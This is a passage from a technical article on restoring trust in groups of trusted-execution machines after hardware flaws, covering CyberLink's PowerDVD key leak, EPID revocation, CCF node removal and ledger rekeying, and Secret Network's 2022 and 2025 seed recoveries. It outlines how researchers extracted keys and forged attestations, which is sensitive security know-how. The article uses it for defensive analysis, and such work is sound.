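CyberLink's PowerDVD shows the risk of accepting such machines indefinitely. When van Schaik and colleagues studied it, PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt the discs, and CyberLink's server sent these keys to any machine that passed attestation, including machines that Intel had marked as out of date.

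CyberLink had a commercial reason for this, because strict enforcement would have stopped many customers from playing discs they had paid for. Its customers were home users, who would have had to install BIOS updates by hand to get trusted status, which is awkward and can damage the motherboard. Intel had also dropped SGX from its consumer processors, so many customers had older hardware that could never reach trusted status.

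The researchers used the Foreshadow attack to take the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They then wrote a Python script that signed attestations with this key, and ran CyberLink's program outside SGX. CyberLink's server accepted the attestations as genuine and sent the disc keys. The researchers used these keys to play a disc in the free VLC player on a Linux machine without SGX.

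They recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different keys. If a pirated film appeared, the company could trace it to a group and revoke that group's key for future discs. This limits the damage for films because later discs are protected. It would help the hospitals much less, since a leaked medical history can't be replaced. The hospitals also have only three machines to update, so they have little reason to copy CyberLink's policy.

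### Revoking a single machine

A vendor may need to revoke one machine whose key has leaked without revoking others of the same model. Intel's older scheme, EPID, made this difficult because its signatures did not identify the machine.

Each EPID signature contains two numbers, *B* and *K* = *B*^*f*, where *f* is part of the machine's secret key. In the anonymous mode, *B* is random, so two signatures from the same machine look unrelated. If Intel has a machine's leaked key, it puts the key on a list. The verifier then calculates *B*^*f* for every *f* on the list and rejects the signature if any result equals *K*.

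When Intel knows that a signature came from a compromised machine but doesn't have the machine's key, it can list the signature's pair, *B*′ and *K*′. Every time a machine in the same EPID group attests, it must prove, without revealing its own *f*, that *f* does not give *K*′ when applied to *B*′. It needs a proof for each pair on the list.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds to make each proof and 3 to check it. With 720,000 entries, a machine would need 720,000 × 0.005 = 3,600 seconds, or one hour, to make the proofs for one attestation. An attacker could cause this delay deliberately by publishing keys from 720,000 processors. At $50 each, the processors would cost $36 million, and the attack would slow attestation for every machine in the EPID group, possibly millions of them. Intel could also revoke a whole EPID group at once, but that would shut out all its honest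 machines.

EPID is no longer in use. Intel closed its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025 because it no longer serviced many of the products that relied on EPID. It had dropped EPID from its larger server processors years earlier, starting with the third-generation Xeon Scalable line. Intel says data centre customers preferred the newer scheme because it gave them more control.

In the newer scheme, each platform has its own certificate, and the verifier checks it against a list of revoked ones. A long list adds little work, because the machine no longer has to prove anything about each entry. The list still has to fit in memory, and Intel has enlarged its verification enclave to hold long ones. Separate certificates also let a group recognise individual machines and keep its own blacklist. The group needs its own because Intel can revoke only the keys it knows are stolen, and thieves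 have good reason not to reveal a theft.

### Removing a member from the group

Before removing any machines, the group should stop admitting new ones, or an attacker may enrol a fake member while the others are looking for those already in the group. Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to block affected machines as soon as a vulnerability is known, without waiting for the vendor's TCB recovery. Developers need to write the code for this beforehand, because if admission is automatic and cannot be turned off, the group must first agree on a new version of the program and install it everywhere.

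In CCF, every admission needs a vote, so the members only have to stop approving new nodes. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* describes how they remove existing ones. A member proposes the removal, and if the members vote for it, the node retires. If it was the primary node, which orders the group's transactions, the remaining nodes elect another. The operator should keep the retired machine running until they have queried the service and found the node listed as safe to remove. The operator then shuts the machine down and deletes its entry, after which the members can replace the key that encrypts the ledger.

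Members sign their proposals and ballots with their own private keys. These keys belong to people and organisations, so a thief who takes everything from C's TEE still can't vote on behalf of hospital C. If the group decides by simple majority, A and B can remove C even if C objects.

The hospitals must also prevent C from coming back. A removed node could try to join under a new identity, and CCF would record it as pending. The members should refuse it, and they can also withdraw approval from its program. On AMD hardware, Microsoft provides proposals that remove a trusted measurement or security policy from the service's records. Withdrawing approval helps when the old version lacks a defence against the new attack, but it won't stop C from running the new version on the same flawed processor, so the hospitals need to block the processor too.

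Voting deals with the machines that members already know about. To find the others, a group can require each member to attest again at regular intervals. Otherwise, a machine that passed attestation in 2024 stays in the group even if Intel marks it as out of date in 2026.

The interval between attestations limits how long an unpatched machine can stay in the group. If members attest every 30 days and the group allows a further 30 days to install a fix, the last unpatched machine leaves within 60 days of the new TCB level. Each check must use a fresh challenge and the newest collateral. Attesting more often reveals problems sooner, but makes the group more dependent on the vendor's servers and more likely to lose members to errors like the one in May 2025.

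### Why identity rules survive a forged attestation

Re-attestation finds operators who are slow to patch, but not attackers with a stolen attestation key. Suppose an attacker buys a second-hand server and extracts its key with TEE.fail, using equipment that costs under $1,000 according to The Hacker News. The attacker can then use a laptop to sign a statement with any values they choose, including the approved measurement and the newest security version. The statement passes every check A makes on it, and raising the minimum version doesn't help because TEE.fail works on fully updated machines.

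If A also requires a signature from one of the three hospitals, made with a key that the hospital's managers keep away from the servers, the attacker can't produce it, even with a perfect forged attestation. A forged attestation is also not enough to satisfy any other rule that relies on something outside the TEE, such as a vote or a deposit of money.

A machine can join the committee that holds Oasis's keys only with approval from the network's governance. To run Sapphire or Cipher, its two confidential services, an operator must be a validator with at least 5 million ROSE (the network's currency) staked. The blockchain enforces both rules, and Oasis says that stolen attestation keys can't be used to bypass them. Oasis also keeps a blacklist of processors, which it can update quickly, and it added further requirements for committee members after researchers privately warned it about Battering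 RAM and WireTap.

Oasis makes this claim in a post contrasting itself with its competitors, but the reasoning is sound for attacks by strangers. It doesn't cover a validator that already meets the rules and attacks its own machine. Oasis relies on its older SGX hardware to protect against that.

An allowlist, which Secret Network has also used, is stricter than the processor blacklist. A blacklist blocks keys from chips the group already distrusts, but the attacker's second-hand server would not be on it. An allowlist admits only named machines or operators, so the attacker would need a key from one of those machines.

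Some groups may also want proof that a machine is in a known data centre, because vendors will not patch certain physical attacks. An attestation doesn't include the machine's location, so someone else has to vouch for the location, such as an auditor who reads each chip's identifier on site and signs a list of them. The verifier then checks that the identifier in an attestation is on the list.

This works only if nobody took the chip's key before the audit. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that an attacker could extract a key months or years before installation, for example from a processor later sold second-hand. The attacker could then forge an attestation on a laptop somewhere else, and it would contain an identifier from the auditor's list. The data centre should therefore buy new machines through a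 supply chain it trusts. The auditor also has to return from time to time, since someone could move a server after the first visit.

| Rule | Does it stop a stranger with a stolen attestation key? | Does it stop a member's own administrator? | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum security version | Not if the key came from a patched machine | Only until the administrator can forge attestations or attack a patched machine | Owners of unpatched or old hardware |
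| Processor blacklist | Only if the key came from a listed chip | Only if the group has listed the chip | Owners of listed chips |
| Stake | Only if the stranger can't afford it | No | People without the money |
| Vote or operator allowlist | Yes, unless the members approve the stranger by mistake | No | Anyone the members don't know or trust |
| Chip allowlist | Yes, unless the key came from a listed chip | No | Owners of unlisted chips |
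| Known data centre | Yes, with the same exception | Mostly, against physical attacks, if the administrator can't enter | Anyone who runs machines at home or at work |

Identity rules have almost no downside for the hospitals, which already know each other and don't want to admit a fourth machine from a stranger. The rules are a bigger drawback for an open blockchain. Secret Network deliberately let nodes register without the stake needed to propose blocks (38,692 SCRT, or about $35,100 in October 2022). Van Schaik and colleagues explain that block explorers and developers' services benefit from being able to query the encrypted state. Whoever controls an allowlist can also use it to shut out competitors.

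An open network can reduce this drawback by having a small committee with strict admission rules hold the long-term secrets. Anyone may run the other nodes, which get only the keys they need for a particular task. Oasis designed its network on the principle that not every node needs constant access to every key. A group that wants every node to hold the whole secret should use identity rules, because otherwise it must trust every processor of every type it accepts.

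### Keeping a majority

A service may stop working if its operators remove affected machines too quickly. Suppose seven machines run a CCF service and five have a flawed processor. The service needs a majority of four to commit any change. If the operators switch off all five at once, the other two can't commit anything, including the vote to admit replacements. The operators would then have to use CCF's emergency recovery.

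The members can avoid this by voting the five out while they are still running. Each removal shrinks the group, so the majority falls from four to two by the time only two machines are left. But both of those machines must then be running to form a majority, so a single crash would stop the service.

It is better to add replacements before removing any machines. If three machines with unaffected processors join first, the group grows to ten. Removing the five affected machines then leaves five, which can survive two crashes. The new machines receive the old secret when they join, but this does no harm because the group will replace that secret anyway. For software updates, Microsoft similarly recommends stopping one old node and starting one new node at a time.

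Some replication protocols are designed to tolerate members that send false information as well as members that crash. They usually need more than two-thirds of the members to agree, so they halt after losing fewer members than protocols that tolerate only crashes. A group of seven members with equal votes would need five to agree, so switching off three would halt it.

An orderly removal leaves compromised machines in the group for a little longer. This delay does little harm if the attack only lets someone read memory, because the attacker already has the old secret and the group has not yet made the new one. But if the attack lets someone alter a member's code, the affected machines could corrupt records or interfere with the replacement of nodes. CCF has no defence against this because its design depends on the TEEs working. In that case, the hospitals may do better to shut everything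 down and recover from a trusted copy of the ledger, even though doctors would be without the database for a while.

### A checklist for removal

The steps below are ordered for a flaw the vendor has fixed. If there is no fix, as with WireTap or TEE.fail, patching and attesting again achieve little, and the group has to decide which machines to remove by who owns each one and where it is.

| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
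|---|---|---|
| 1. Close registration | Stop all automatic admissions and pending votes | A node joins, or receives the secret, after the closing time |
| 2. List the members | Match each node to a processor, an operator and a place | Nobody can vouch for a node |
| 3. Update the verifier | Ask for early collateral, set a minimum evaluation data number, and exclude affected processors by type if the vendor has not yet marked them | A test machine without the fix still passes |
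| 4. Patch and attest again | Give members a deadline and a fresh challenge | A member doesn't answer, or is still out of date after patching (check for old certificates or a missing BIOS update first) |
| 5. Add replacements | Admit named machines with unaffected processors | After the planned removals, one crash would cost the group its majority |
| 6. Remove the rest | Vote out unknown, silent and unpatched nodes one at a time, and switch each one off once its removal has committed | A removal doesn't commit, or a removed node still takes part |
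| 7. Block their return | Blacklist the processors and withdraw approval from vulnerable versions of the program | A removed machine can rejoin under a new identity |
| 8. Replace the secret | Send the new secret only to the members that remain | A removed machine can read a record written afterwards |
| 9. Reopen registration | Add an identity rule if the flaw allowed forged attestations | A node joins with nothing but a valid attestation |

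## How Secret Network recovered in 2022 and 2025

Secret Network has worked through most of this checklist twice. In October 2022, SCRT Labs, which developed the network, closed registration within days of learning that researchers had extracted the shared seed, but it had no code for replacing the seed. It had that code by September 2025 and changed the seed before the WireTap attack became public.

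### How the researchers got the seed

Secret Network launched its private smart contracts in September 2020 and was still using its original 256-bit seed two years later. Every node's enclave derived two keys from the seed, one to decrypt users' messages to contracts and one to decrypt the contracts' stored data, such as account balances. The encrypted messages are on a public blockchain, so anyone could copy them and look for the key later.

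When ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022, Secret Network's documentation told operators to use Intel's server platform, but the network also accepted other machines. The community thought its nodes were safe because none of the processors in the original attack supported that platform. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with a Rocket Lake Xeon and registered it by following the public instructions. Intel's attestation service still rated it as trusted. Registering cost 1 SCRT, less than a dollar, according to Genkin and Garman in *SGX.Fail*.

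The network sent the server the seed, and the enclave sealed it to disk. The researchers stopped the enclave just after it expanded its AES sealing key into the ten round keys the cipher uses. ÆPIC Leak exposed only part of each round key, but AES computes most of each round key by XORing parts of the previous one, so the researchers worked out the missing pieces and decrypted the sealed file.

The researchers proved that they had the mainnet seed, without publishing it, by signing a message with a key derived from it. Anyone could check the signature against the network's public key. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' public account, they then disposed of the mainnet keys. A thief with the same seed could have read every user's payment history since launch but could not have forged transactions, because the blockchain's consensus does not depend on enclaves.

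### Closing registration and ejecting nodes

Secret Network (2022) dates the researchers' report to 3 October, while SGX.Fail dates the start of the disclosure to 1 October. SCRT Labs confirmed the attack with the researchers and, on 4 October, revoked its credential for Intel's attestation service. New nodes needed an attestation report signed by that service to register, so none could join. This shut out secure machines as well as vulnerable ones, but SCRT Labs could do it quickly because it alone held the credential.

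Blocking new attestation reports did not affect machines that had already joined. SGX.Fail divides the attack into two phases. The attacker first registers a vulnerable machine, which requires a suitable PC but no special skill. The attacker then extracts the seed from the machine's sealed copy, offline and at any later time. Someone who had registered in September could therefore still extract the seed in November, or years later. The freeze would not have interrupted such a node either, because it could restart from its sealed copy.

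SCRT Labs now had to identify vulnerable machines before Intel's status distinguished them from unaffected ones. The company worked with Intel and the researchers on an allowlist of unaffected processor types. An EPID signature doesn't reveal which machine produced it, but identifies the machine's group. All processors in a group are of the same type, so a verifier can reject an affected type by rejecting its groups.

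On 2 November a network upgrade ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets. Those nodes could return only after patching every known vulnerability, while machines on the allowlist could register again. The upgrade could delete only the copy of the seed stored by the node's software, not any copy the operator had saved elsewhere.

SCRT Labs published its account on 29 November, the day Intel began rejecting some of the unpatched machines. For eight weeks, users had been sending private transactions without being told that outsiders had extracted the seed protecting those transactions. The company says the delay kept others from exploiting the flaw. That is a good reason for waiting until 2 November, because an announcement would have told the owners of vulnerable nodes what they could extract, but it is a weaker reason for the next four weeks, when SCRT Labs was also keeping to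 the researchers' timetable.

### Did anyone else take the seed?

SCRT Labs said it was confident that no data had leaked. Each node that registers posts its enclave's details to the blockchain, so the company could count the vulnerable machines. They made up less than 5% of the nodes that had ever joined. About 20 had joined since ÆPIC Leak became public, including all the researchers' machines. Secret Network says it could link nearly all the others to known, non-malicious operators with similar hardware.

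The count of 20 leaves out vulnerable machines that joined before 9 August. Their owners had the same sealed seed and could have used the attack once its code was public. Researchers reported ÆPIC Leak to Intel in December 2021, so some people knew of it for eight months before the count begins. Knowing who runs a machine also doesn't reveal whether they extracted the seed, because extraction leaves no trace on the blockchain.

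The count also misses anyone who joined secretly. Suppose an attacker runs one sound node and owns one vulnerable PC. The attacker gets an attestation report for the PC from Intel, but gives it directly to the sound node instead of posting it on the blockchain. The sound node's enclave checks the report and encrypts the seed to the PC. The attacker then has a sealed seed on a vulnerable machine, and the blockchain has no record of the PC. SCRT Labs called offline attacks theoretically possible but not plausible, without explaining why. Joining secretly only requires calling one function in the node's software, which is much easier than extracting the seed afterward.

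The researchers told users that the confidentiality of past transactions was "no longer guaranteed", but did not claim that a malicious party had taken the seed. Van Schaik and colleagues wrote that nobody could ever give guarantees about transactions made under a leaked seed. They held this view because they had carried out the attack themselves and no record could show that nobody else had.

The two positions are compatible because SCRT Labs was judging how likely a theft was, while the researchers were describing what anyone could prove. SCRT Labs may well be right that nobody else took the seed. But a user who would be badly harmed by the release of an old payment history should follow the researchers' advice and plan for the possibility that someone did.

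### The first rotation

In November 2022 the network still had no way to change its seed. SCRT Labs added one in version 1.7.1, some time between then and August 2023, when version 1.10 came out. After installing the upgrade, a node noticed that it lacked the new seed and asked for it from a server run by SCRT Labs, the seed service. Secret Network describes the exchange:

1. The node sends the service an attestation report.
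2. The service replies with a random 4-byte challenge linked to the node's public key.
3. The node produces a second report that includes the challenge, which shows that it can still get reports certified by Intel.
4. The service verifies the second report and sends the seed.

The upgrade left existing data encrypted under the original seed, so nodes had to keep that seed too. New nodes received both seeds at registration. SCRT Labs changed the format of stored values so that an enclave could determine which seed to use.

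The rotation protected new messages and newly written data from a thief who had only the original seed, but not anything written earlier, some of which was still current. If Alice had 500 tokens in 2022 and did not touch her account for two years, a thief with the original seed could still read her balance in 2024, because no enclave had rewritten it under the new seed.

Keeping the old seeds also means a later theft exposes more data than an earlier one. After the second rotation, in September 2025, the network had three seeds. The table assumes that a thief copies every seed a node holds and then loses access to the network.

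| Data written under | Theft in 2022 | Theft in 2024 | Theft in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seed (from 2020) | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Second seed (from version 1.7.1) | Safe | Readable | Readable |
| Third seed (from September 2025) | Safe | Safe | Readable |

In the terms used earlier, the network gained post-compromise security but not forward secrecy.

SCRT Labs planned a second stage in which enclaves would decrypt all the old data and re-encrypt it under the current seed. In the original format, an enclave needed an entry's plaintext name to decrypt its value. The new format removed that requirement, but the code for going through all of a contract's entries was still in development.

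SCRT Labs does not appear to have finished this second stage. In *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.21*, published in September 2025, the developers called the second rotation "lazy" because it applied the new seed to data written after the upgrade and left full re-encryption to future releases. In January 2026, Secret Network (2026) confirmed that enclaves still had to decrypt older data with previous seeds, and its plans for the year did not include re-encryption.

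### What the seed service could have done

In the published protocol, a node attests to the seed service but the service does not attest to the node, so operators could not use the exchange to check what program the service ran or whether it kept the seed somewhere unsafe. If the service had been hacked or run dishonestly, it could have leaked the new seed, handed out one that an attacker had chosen, or withheld the seed from upgraded nodes.

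However, users already had to trust SCRT Labs with the seed, because at that time any program the company signed could open the sealed copies. The service probably added little to what a dishonest SCRT Labs could do, but an outsider who broke into it could get the seed without attacking a processor.

SCRT Labs later reduced its own power over the sealed seed. According to *Secret Network v 1.18*, nodes began sealing the seed to the exact program, so the old enclave must export it before a new version can read it. Because a faulty new version could then leave the network unable to run, the developers added an emergency procedure. Validators with 66% of the voting power, or any 11 from a fixed list of 25, can approve an export to a repaired version. Eleven dishonest validators from that list could use the same procedure to export the seed to a program that leaks it.

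### A faster response to Downfall

In August 2023, researchers disclosed Downfall, another vulnerability in Intel processors. SCRT Labs froze registration again, and the validators approved version 1.10 in a one-day vote. Secret Network (2023) planned to require patched machines from 14 August, five weeks before Intel's enforcement on 19 September. Existing nodes had until 21 August to patch or move to another machine.

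After that date, an unpatched node could not register or restart, but one that never restarted could apparently keep running. The proposal did not include a new seed.

### Closing the network before WireTap

SCRT Labs had new defences in place before researchers published WireTap in the autumn of 2025. Version 1.22 stopped accepting new nodes and set up an allowlist of known machines, including the validators and the servers that answer users' queries. The researchers had used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and read confidential data. According to Secret Network, the researchers gave assurances that they had taken nothing from the main network.

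The company's accounts differ on when it changed the seed. Its statement on WireTap lists the change among the protections in version 1.22, but *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.21* and the 2026 roadmap place it in version 1.21.6. Validators approved version 1.21.6 on 11 September (Secret Network, 2025).

If 1.21.6 contained the only rotation, SCRT Labs replaced the seed before it closed registration. An attacker with a forged attestation could then have joined between 1.21.6 and 1.22 and received the new seed. A second rotation in 1.22 would have replaced that seed, and any upgrade since 1.21.6 can include a rotation. But the accounts describe only one, so it is safest to assume that the gap existed. Nobody has reported an attacker using it.

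TEE.fail extended the attack to newer Xeons in October. Secret Network took no further action on the network itself, because it considered the measures against WireTap sufficient. They probably were sufficient against outsiders, since the allowlist of trusted machines would keep out a forged node. But the risk from listed operators had grown, because more of the machines on the list could now be vulnerable to their own administrators. SCRT Labs said that physical attacks are effectively impossible in a data centre, but it was describing the cloud servers behind its other products. The allowlist did not require machines to be in a data centre.

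### Reopening the network

SCRT Labs wanted to let new operators join again without relying on attestation alone. Version 1.23 let the network's stakeholders add machines by vote and admitted any machine on Microsoft Azure without a vote. Azure has its own attestation authority, which can confirm that a machine is in one of Microsoft's data centres.

| Version | Date | Who could join |
|---|---|---|
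| 1.21.6 | September 2025 | Any machine that passed attestation |
| 1.22 | September 2025 | Nobody outside the allowlist |
| 1.23 | Late 2025 | Machines approved by vote, and any Azure machine |
| 1.24 | Planned for early 2026 | As before, but no processors that Intel has stopped servicing |
| 1.25 | 2026 | Also machines checked by Proof of Cloud |
| 1.27.2 | Later in 2026 | Only machines on the allowlist, including those on Azure |

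Version 1.24 excluded Xeon E-2200 processors and older ones. *Upcoming Network Upgrades* had given December 2025 as the planned date, but the change slipped into 2026. Removing these processors protects the network from flaws that Intel will no longer fix, but it also removes the older form of SGX, which Oasis credits with protecting its key managers from WireTap. Operators who replaced them with Scalable Xeons moved to hardware that Intel still patches but that is more exposed to physical attacks. Secret Network said it would consider requiring proof of location for Scalable Xeons in particular, which would address that exposure.

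Version 1.25 supports Proof of Cloud, according to *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25*. SCRT Labs formed this consortium with Phala, Oasis and others, and its members check that one another's servers are in data centres that prevent physical access.

The allowlist identifies each machine by a number derived from its processor platform. That number can change when the operator resets SGX, replaces the processor or installs certain BIOS updates. Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model* warns operators that they must then register the new number. A node can therefore lose its place on the list when its operator installs a security update that Secret Network wants installed.

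From version 1.25, an operator could replace a machine's number with one transaction and no new vote. The new machine has to pass attestation with the same validator key as the old one. Secret Network's *Allowlist and machine replacement* tells operators to copy this key from a file on the old server to the new one, so the key also exists outside any enclave. Someone who stole that file and could forge an attestation might be able to swap a listed machine for a fake one. The allowlist would be safer if replacements also needed a signature from a key that the operator keeps off the server.

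Version 1.27.2 no longer had the exemption for Azure. To add a new machine, its owner must deposit 5,000 SCRT and win a seven-day vote, or deposit 12,500 SCRT and win a one-day vote. Passing the vote does not change the list, so someone must then send a second transaction. At the price in the summer of 2026, before a planned issue of new coins, 5,000 SCRT was worth about $170. This is too little to deter an attacker, so the protection comes from the voters.

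### Who will run the next recovery

In July 2026 SCRT Labs announced in *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* that it would stop supporting the network on 1 September. One of its reasons was a recent theft through a bridge, software that moves tokens between blockchains. SCRT Labs said the theft did not affect the network's privacy protocol.

A community group proposed in *Secret^3* to take over, with a budget for four to six engineers and a lead who knows SGX. The group scheduled a vote on its first upgrade for 11 to 18 August (*Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade*). The instructions for version 1.27.2 direct operators to a server under the group's name, which suggests that the group did take over.

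The new team will have to respond to the next hardware flaw using code that it says nobody has maintained well for some time. A developer supporting the plan said the group intends to replace the existing contract engine rather than change it. That makes it less likely that anyone will finish re-encrypting the old data in its present form.

Control of the allowlist may also be concentrated. The same developer reported that the blockchain had stopped when its largest validator went offline, and accused SCRT Labs and its associates of moving their stake to it. The network needs two-thirds of the stake to produce blocks, so the offline validators must have held about a third or more. A vote needs only 33.4% turnout, so a holder of that size could approve a machine alone if few others vote.

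Even shutting the network down would not protect its old data, because former validators may still have sealed seeds on their disks and copies of the blockchain would remain. In January 2026 Secret Network was considering a design that would have each node seal only part of the seed, so opening one file would no longer reveal the whole seed. The company acknowledged that this would not fully protect against physical attacks. The change also would not remove the complete copies that earlier versions had already sealed.

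### Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE

According to Secret Network, the WireTap researchers also extracted sensitive data from three other projects built on SGX (Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE) and named Secret Network as the only project that had acted beforehand. Secret Network made these claims while promoting its own response.

Of the three, Phala Network has published a key design useful for comparison. Its *Key Management Protocol* assumes that attackers will eventually break some TEEs. A separate key manager holds the root key and gives each machine, called a worker, only the keys for the applications it runs. The key manager changes these keys regularly, and workers delete the old ones. A storage service re-encrypts the applications' data as the keys change. If Phala suspects that a worker is compromised, the key manager stops sending it new keys.

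In theory, Phala's design limits the damage from a theft much better than Secret Network's, in which every node can read every contract's data back to 2020. But it depends entirely on the key manager, which Phala acknowledges is a single point of failure. Phala argues that the key manager's code is small enough to review thoroughly, but code review doesn't protect a root key from someone who can read the processor's memory. Phala suggests splitting key generation and derivation among several parties so that no single machine would need to hold the whole root key.

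## Replacing the group's secret

Secret Network's first rotation relied on a server run by one company. In CCF and in a design by Oasis, the group's own machines create the new secret and send it to one another. A thief can't compute the new secret from the old one in either system, but may still receive it by controlling a member machine during the rotation.

### How CCF replaces its ledger secret

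A rotation in CCF starts with a vote. One hospital signs a proposal to rekey the ledger, and the others vote on it. Under the default rules described by Howard and colleagues, a proposal needs more than half of the members, so A and B can pass it without C. The change takes effect as soon as the proposal passes. If the current ledger secret is L1, Microsoft describes the following process:

1. The primary node creates a new random secret, L2.
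2. It encrypts L2 separately to each trusted node's public encryption key and records the copies in the ledger. Each node decrypts its own copy.
3. It encrypts L2 under a wrapping key, splits the wrapping key into recovery shares, and encrypts each share to one member's public key.
4. It encrypts L1 under L2 and records the result.
5. The nodes encrypt all later transactions under L2. Earlier transactions stay as they are, under L1.

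Microsoft's *Built-in Maps* lists the public tables that hold the encrypted secrets and shares. A node rebuilding the service after a crash has to read these tables before it has any secret of its own.

Hospital C may receive a recovery share in step 3 even after the others have removed its machine, because the share belongs to the hospital as a member. With a threshold of two, C can't use its share alone. If A and B no longer trust hospital C, they should remove it as a member too, and CCF will then issue new shares. Recovery would then need both A and B, so if either lost its private key, neither could decrypt the ledger after a total failure. They could lower the threshold to one, but then either hospital could open the ledger alone.

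Members can also issue new shares without rekeying the ledger. That helps if someone has lost or leaked a share, but it does nothing against a thief who has L1.

### Why C must leave first

Suppose a thief reads the memory of C's enclave when the ledger has 50,000 transactions. The thief gets L1 and the private key that C uses to decrypt new ledger secrets. The hospitals remove C at transaction 50,010 and rekey the ledger at transaction 50,040, so only A and B receive L2.

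With a copy of the ledger, the thief can read everything up to transaction 50,040, including the 30 transactions after C left. They may well be able to get a copy, because CCF stores the ledger outside the TEE, on disks that the operators control. L1 can't decrypt any later transactions. The thief also can't work out L2 from L1 and its encryption under L2, because AES, the cipher that CCF uses, doesn't reveal its key to someone who has both a message and its encryption.

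Now suppose the hospitals rekey at 50,010 and remove C at 50,040. The primary also encrypts L2 with C's public key and records that copy in the ledger. The thief can decrypt it with C's private key on any computer, even if C is already switched off. Removing C afterwards doesn't help, because nobody can delete an entry from the ledger. The thief can read every new transaction until the hospitals rekey again, and the second rekey won't protect the transactions already encrypted with L2.

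A CCF proposal can contain several actions, so the hospitals could try to remove C and rekey in one vote. Two votes are safer because the hospitals can then check that C has retired before the new secret exists. If the attack lets someone alter C's code, it is especially important that C is not the primary during the rekey, because the primary chooses the new secret.

### The chain of old secrets

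Step 4 lets anyone with the newest secret recover all the earlier ones. Suppose the hospitals follow the right order and later rekey once more, to L3. A thief then breaks into A and copies L3. The ledger contains L2 encrypted under L3, and L1 encrypted under L2, so the thief can recover both with two small decryptions and read every transaction since the service began. If the hospitals had rekeyed every month for ten years, the thief would need about 120 decryptions, which a laptop could do in well under a second.

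CCF therefore has post-compromise security but no forward secrecy. Microsoft included the chain so that members can recover the whole ledger with only their latest shares. Without the chain, they would have to keep every old share, and losing too many from one period would make that period's records unrecoverable.

Removing the chain alone would not protect the history. The ledger also contains each secret from A's time as a member, encrypted to A's public key. Someone who steals A's private key can decrypt those copies directly.

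For the hospitals, rekeying more often limits what a thief can read after C leaves, but not what a thief can read by breaking into A or B. One rekey after each removal gives them most of the benefit. A monthly schedule would add protection only against a thief who copied the ledger secret but not the node's private key, or one who broke in unnoticed and no longer has a usable copy of that key.

### The service's identity key

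C also held the service's private identity key, which every trusted node shares. Rekeying the ledger does not replace this key. Users' software uses the matching public key to recognise the service and to check its receipts, which are signed statements that a transaction is in the ledger.

A thief with this key can run a fake copy of the service that users' software accepts as genuine. The thief also has to redirect users' connections, which a cloud provider or network administrator could do. A doctor might then send new records to the thief and get false ones back. The new ledger secret doesn't protect those new records, because they never reach the ledger. Connections that someone recorded before the theft should be safe, since CCF uses temporary keys for them.

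The thief can also forge receipts. A node signs each receipt, and the service uses its key to certify the node, as in the connections that Microsoft's *Node-to-Node Channels* describes. So the thief can invent a node, certify it with the stolen key, and sign a receipt for a transaction that never happened, such as a patient's consent to a study. An outsider who checks the receipt offline would accept it.

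Renewing the service's certificate does not fix this. Renewal changes only the dates, Microsoft explains, so the stolen private key still matches the certificate. CCF creates a new identity key only when a service starts for the first time or after disaster recovery. The hospitals would have to shut down a working service and recover it:

1. The operators copy all the ledger files, stop the service, and start a node in recovery mode from the most complete ledger. The node restores the public transactions under a new identity, and other nodes join it.
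2. The members vote on a proposal that names both the old and the new identity.
3. Enough members to meet the threshold decrypt their shares and submit them. The nodes then recover the ledger secrets and read the private transactions. The service can't process anything new during this time.
4. The operators send the new certificate to every user.

Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* calls the procedure burdensome and recommends it only for a service that will not recover by itself. Still, a thief who could read L1 in C's memory could also read the identity key there. If the hospitals replace either secret because of the theft, they should replace both. Before starting the procedure, they should stop accepting new records and let A and B catch up, to avoid losing recent transactions.

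The third step is risky if a thief is still active, because the members send decrypted shares to the new service. A thief who collected two shares through a fake service could decrypt the entire history. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, the vote names the identities partly to ensure that members recover the right network. Before voting, the hospitals should also confirm by phone or in person whose machine created the new identity, since a forged attestation would look genuine.

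After recovery, outsiders still need the old public key to check old receipts, and the thief can still sign false receipts for transactions from before the identity changed. The ledger records when it changed, so a checker can reject any receipt signed with the old key for a later transaction. For earlier transactions, the checker has to compare the receipt with the ledger itself.

| Key | Could a thief get it from C's memory? | Does a ledger rekey replace it? | What the hospitals should do |
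|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger secret | Yes | Yes | Remove C, then rekey |
| Service identity key | Yes | No | Run disaster recovery and send out the new certificate |
| C's own node keys | Yes | No | Remove C before creating any new secret |
| Wrapping key for recovery | Possibly, if C created it | Yes | Rekey, which also issues new shares |
| Members' private keys | No, if the hospitals keep them off the servers | No | Replace them only if there is another reason to suspect a theft |

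### How Oasis replaces a master secret

The machines on Oasis's key manager committee hold a master secret and use it to derive the keys for the stored data of confidential services such as Sapphire. Under its 2023 design document ADR 0022, Oasis numbers the master secrets by generation and replaces them at a set interval, measured in epochs, the network's fixed periods of time. Suppose the committee has seven members and is moving from generation 4 to generation 5.

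1. **Proposal.** When the interval has passed, each member picks a random moment in the epoch to act. The first one to do so has its enclave choose a random secret, encrypt it to the other members' enclaves and its own, sign the result, and publish it on the blockchain.
2. **First check.** The blockchain accepts the proposal only if it comes from a committee member, has the next generation number, and includes encrypted copies for a majority of the committee, here at least four. It allows one proposal per epoch.
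3. **Storage.** Each member's enclave decrypts its copy, checks it against a published checksum, and seals it to disk. The member then announces the new checksum to show that it has the secret.
4. **Acceptance.** At the next epoch, the blockchain counts these announcements. If at least four members have stored the secret, it becomes generation 5. Otherwise the committee tries again with a new proposal.
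5. **Activation.** The members load the stored secret, check it once more, and start using it. A member that missed the proposal copies the secret from another enclave.

CCF uses a new secret immediately, whereas Oasis waits until a majority of members have it. Waiting makes it less likely that a crash of a few machines will destroy the secret and leave any data encrypted under it unreadable. It is better for the proposer to encrypt the secret to every member it can, because if it included only four and one was offline, only three would store the secret, short of a majority, and the rotation would fail.

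The checksums let a new member verify old secrets without trusting the machine that supplies them. Each checksum combines a secret with the checksum before it:

checksum₀ = KMAC(secret₀, network ID)

checksum₅ = KMAC(secret₅, checksum₄)

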